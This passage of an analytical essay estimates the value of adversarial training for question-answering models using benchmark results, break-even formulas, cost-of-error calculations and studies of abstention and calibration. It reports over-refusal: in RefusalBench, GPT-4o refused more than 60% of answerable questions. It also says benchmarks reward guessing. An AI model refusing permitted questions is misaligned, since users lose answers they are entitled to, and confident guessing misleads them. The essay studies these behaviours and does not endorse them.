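The medical trial had no retrieval step, so the second part is zero. For identifying conditions, the models' own errors account for 5.1 points and the interaction between user and model for more than 60. For choosing a course of action, the models' errors account for 43.7 points and the interaction for a little over 12. A better model could therefore have helped people considerably to decide what to do, but hardly at all to name the condition, unless it also changed how the conversation went.

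These figures don't show how much of the interaction loss came from incomplete questions and how much from people misunderstanding or rejecting good advice. Adversarial training could reduce the loss from badly worded questions, but it is less likely to help when someone leaves out a symptom. In the training experiments, either the question and passage were supposed to contain everything needed for an answer, or the model learned to abstain when they didn't. If a patient forgets to mention a stiff neck, the model has to ask about it, and none of the adversarial training methods described here teaches that.

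People who ask about a document may lose less than the participants in this trial. A tenant who uploads a lease doesn't have to describe it from memory and can check the clause that the model cites. The model's misreadings probably cause a larger share of the errors in such cases, so a real gain in robustness would be more likely to show in the tenant's results.

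## Estimating what a robustness gain is worth in use

How much adversarial training would help people like the tenant depends on how many of their questions are the hard kind it improves answers to, how much a wrong answer harms them, and whether the system can decline to answer. Published test scores don't provide this information, but they show how common those hard questions must be for the training to be worthwhile.

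### The break-even share of hard questions

Suppose adversarial training raises accuracy by *G* points on hard questions and lowers it by *L* points on ordinary ones. If a share *h* of users' questions are hard, overall accuracy changes by

*hG* − (1 − *h*)*L*

This is positive when *h* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

In the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.3% of the AdversarialQA questions written against RoBERTa after training on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions. After training on the same number of standard questions, it got 12.8% exactly right, so *G* is 8.5. *G* was also 8.5 when the researchers added each set to their original 23,100 training questions. The table shows how much exact-match accuracy RoBERTa lost on other datasets by training on the adversarial writers' questions instead of standard ones.

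| Ordinary questions | Loss, new questions only | Break-even share | Loss, added to original data | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 7.9 | 48% | 5.4 | 39% |
| NewsQA | 4.5 | 35% | 2.6 | 23% |
| TriviaQA | 3.7 | 30% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Natural Questions | None | None | 1.1 | 11% |

If users' ordinary questions resemble NewsQA's, training on the new questions alone raises overall accuracy only when more than 35% of all questions are hard. Accuracy rises by 2 points if half of them are hard, but falls by 3.2 points if only a tenth are. Adding the new questions to existing data instead lowers the break-even share for the first three datasets, because the losses shrink while the gain stays the same.

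There was no loss on Natural Questions, but there may be one on other real queries. Kaushik and colleagues took their passages from that dataset, which they say may be why both kinds of training did equally well on it. The break-even share also depends on the model. BERT gained only 3.3 points on the same hard questions, so its break-even share was 42% with NewsQA and 54% with TriviaQA.

These calculations assume that each benchmark represents a kind of question users ask. This is doubtful for AdversarialQA, whose writers were trying to make a model fail. If RoBERTa gained only half as much on users' own hard questions as on AdversarialQA, the break-even share of hard questions with NewsQA would rise from 35% to 51%. The calculations also require knowing the share of hard questions in real use, which none of the training experiments measured.

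### Accuracy and consistency across wordings

Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they answer reworded questions. Suppose both are 80% accurate when tested on five wordings of every question. One answers all five wordings correctly for 80% of the questions and none correctly for the rest. The other makes errors independently across wordings, so its chance of answering all five wordings of a question correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

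Someone who asks a question once has an 80% chance of a right answer from either system. The difference in consistency matters when a company's customers compare answers or a user rephrases a question. But the erratic system's mistakes are easier to catch, and taking its most common answer to five wordings would make it right at least 94% of the time. The consistent system would stay at 80%, and its wrong answers would look more trustworthy when repeated.

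Real language models are closer to the consistent system. Lunardi and colleagues found that when questions were worded six ways, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of them. If errors were independent, a model with 80% accuracy would do so on at least 74%. Accuracy should therefore be checked separately when training makes a model more consistent. One of Choi's models became less accurate on mathematical questions after such training.

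### The cost of a wrong answer

Accuracy is a poor measure of value when wrong answers do more harm than right answers do good. Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost *c*. A system with accuracy *a* that answers everything is then worth, per question,

*a* − *c*(1 − *a*)

The expected gain per question, *a* − *c*(1 − *a*), is positive only if *a* > *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good (*c* = 4), the system has to be more than 80% accurate to be worth using. At 85% accuracy it gains 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 per question. At 70% it loses 4 × 0.30 − 0.70 = 0.50. A fall of that size is realistic, since the average model lost 14 points of F1 when Miller and colleagues tested models on Reddit posts instead of Wikipedia articles.

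If errors are equally serious on every question, each point of accuracy has the same value, and the break-even share of hard questions doesn't change. The share falls if errors on hard questions are more serious. For example, if a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4 on hard questions and 1 on ordinary ones, each point of accuracy is worth 2.5 times as much on the hard questions, and the break-even share with NewsQA falls from 35% to 17%.

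Most benchmarks don't account for the harm a wrong answer does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten popular ones and finds that nine give no credit for replying "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The paper proposes telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. A threshold of 80% gives a penalty of 4, as in the example above. According to the paper, basing a general benchmark's penalty on real harm is impractical because that harm differs between applications. A company with a single application can at least estimate it roughly.

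### When the system can decline

A robustness gain can be worth much less when a system can decline to answer, because declining avoids the penalty for a mistake. Suppose 85% of questions are ordinary and 15% are hard. A model with standard training gets 90% of the ordinary questions and 60% of the hard ones right, and one with adversarial training gets 88% and 72%. Declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −4.

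| Value per question asked | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.275 | 0.280 |
| Declines all hard questions | 0.425 | 0.340 |

Adversarial training is slightly better if the system must answer every question, but standard training is clearly better if the system can recognise the hard questions and decline them. In that case the 12-point gain on hard questions is worth nothing, because 72% accuracy is still below the 80% needed, and the loss on ordinary questions remains.

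Real systems can't recognise hard questions so reliably. They usually answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold, and that score can be misleading on unfamiliar text. Kamath, Jia and Liang tested this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), using a BERT model trained on SQuAD. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as NewsQA or Natural Questions. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions exactly right, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. A threshold that suits familiar questions therefore lets through too many wrong answers on unfamiliar ones.

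Kamath and colleagues improved on this with a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether an answer is right. It used only the lengths of the passage and the answer and the reading-comprehension model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, so its training data included some unfamiliar text but none from the test source.

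| Share of questions answered | At 80% accuracy | At 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect choice of which questions to answer | 74.9% | 66.6% |

If a correct answer adds 1 and an error subtracts 4, answering every question would lose about 1.0 per question, because the model was right on only 60% of the mixture. Using the calibrator to choose which questions to answer, at 90% accuracy, would gain about 0.15 per question asked, compared with 0.11 using the model's own probability. Both gains are small because the system declines most questions.

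Kamath and colleagues also tried adding 2,000 questions from the third dataset to the BERT model's training data, but this raised the share answered at 80% accuracy only to 51.8%. Using such questions to learn when to decline to answer worked better. However, when the extra questions came from the same source as the unfamiliar test questions, training the BERT model on them worked better. A company that has labelled questions from its own users should therefore try training the model on them first.

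Training on SQuAD 2.0's misleading unanswerable questions hardly changed how well the model could avoid giving wrong answers. Detecting that a passage contains no answer is evidently a different skill from detecting that an answer is likely to be wrong.

### Language models that decline

Language models have similar trouble declining to answer at the right times. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. The questions came without passages, so the study tested recall rather than reading. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1.9 times the reward for a right one in one setting and 5.7 times in the other.

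On new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset used for training, the selector beat a threshold on the original model's confidence. It showed answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the threshold, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. On NQ-Open, which consists of Google queries, the selector showed answers to only 9.5% of questions, 43% of them wrong, and scored slightly worse than a system that never answered. After people checked some of the automatic grading, the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance, but the selector still showed no sign of a benefit.

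Models that have a passage can also refuse to answer too often. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and passages so that some no longer had a reliable answer. With a single passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, refusing for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, the best score was 47.4%. These scores understate how often models notice a problem, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure. The models are also at least a year old.

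Training that raises a model's accuracy can make its confidence less informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions correctly. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the models' own confidence often separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. In 8 of 36 comparisons, the average error rate across all possible thresholds rose despite the higher accuracy. A small classifier that reads the model's internal state was less affected, because the researchers refitted it after training. Zhang and colleagues didn't study adversarial training, but anyone who retrains a model on hard questions should expect to set the threshold again.

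Comparing two systems that can decline to answer requires both the share of questions they answer and their error rate on those answers. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. If a correct answer scores 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −4, the cautious model averages about 0.05 per question asked and the other 0.40. If a wrong answer scores −20, the averages are about 0.04 and −0.88.

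*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold from a labelled sample. For each threshold, the method calculates the error rate among the answered questions and an upper limit that allows for chance. It then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping this limit below a chosen target. For example, if 20 of 200 answered questions are wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but the 95% upper limit is about 14%, so the threshold would meet a target of 15% but not one of 10%. The limit is valid only if the labelled questions resemble those that users will ask, so one calculated from SQuAD would not be valid for a company whose customers ask about leases.

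### What a deployer has to measure

The most useful evidence is a random sample of questions that users have asked, with the documents they asked about. People should judge the answers, because exact matching rejects many good ones. Kamath and colleagues read a sample of 100 confident answers that had been counted as errors, and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or spans with slightly different boundaries.

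Running both models on this sample measures the change in accuracy directly, without the break-even formula, but measuring a small change precisely takes many questions. Suppose adversarial training improves accuracy by 2 points, and exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of questions. With 400 questions, the 95% interval for the improvement is about ±3.8 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 1,400 questions.

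If hard questions make up 5% of use, a random sample of 400 questions contains only about 20 of them, too few to measure accuracy on them reliably. The deployer can collect extra hard questions, measure each model's accuracy on each kind of question separately, and weight the results by each kind's share of the random sample. If the mix of questions changes later, the deployer can reweight the same accuracies by the new shares.

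Someone has to sort the questions into kinds before seeing either model's answers. Defining "hard" as whatever the current model got wrong would raise the same selection problem as the challenge sets of edited Wikipedia passages. It is better to base the definition on the question and the document. For example, a question could count as hard if the lease contains a second date or sum that could be mistaken for the answer.
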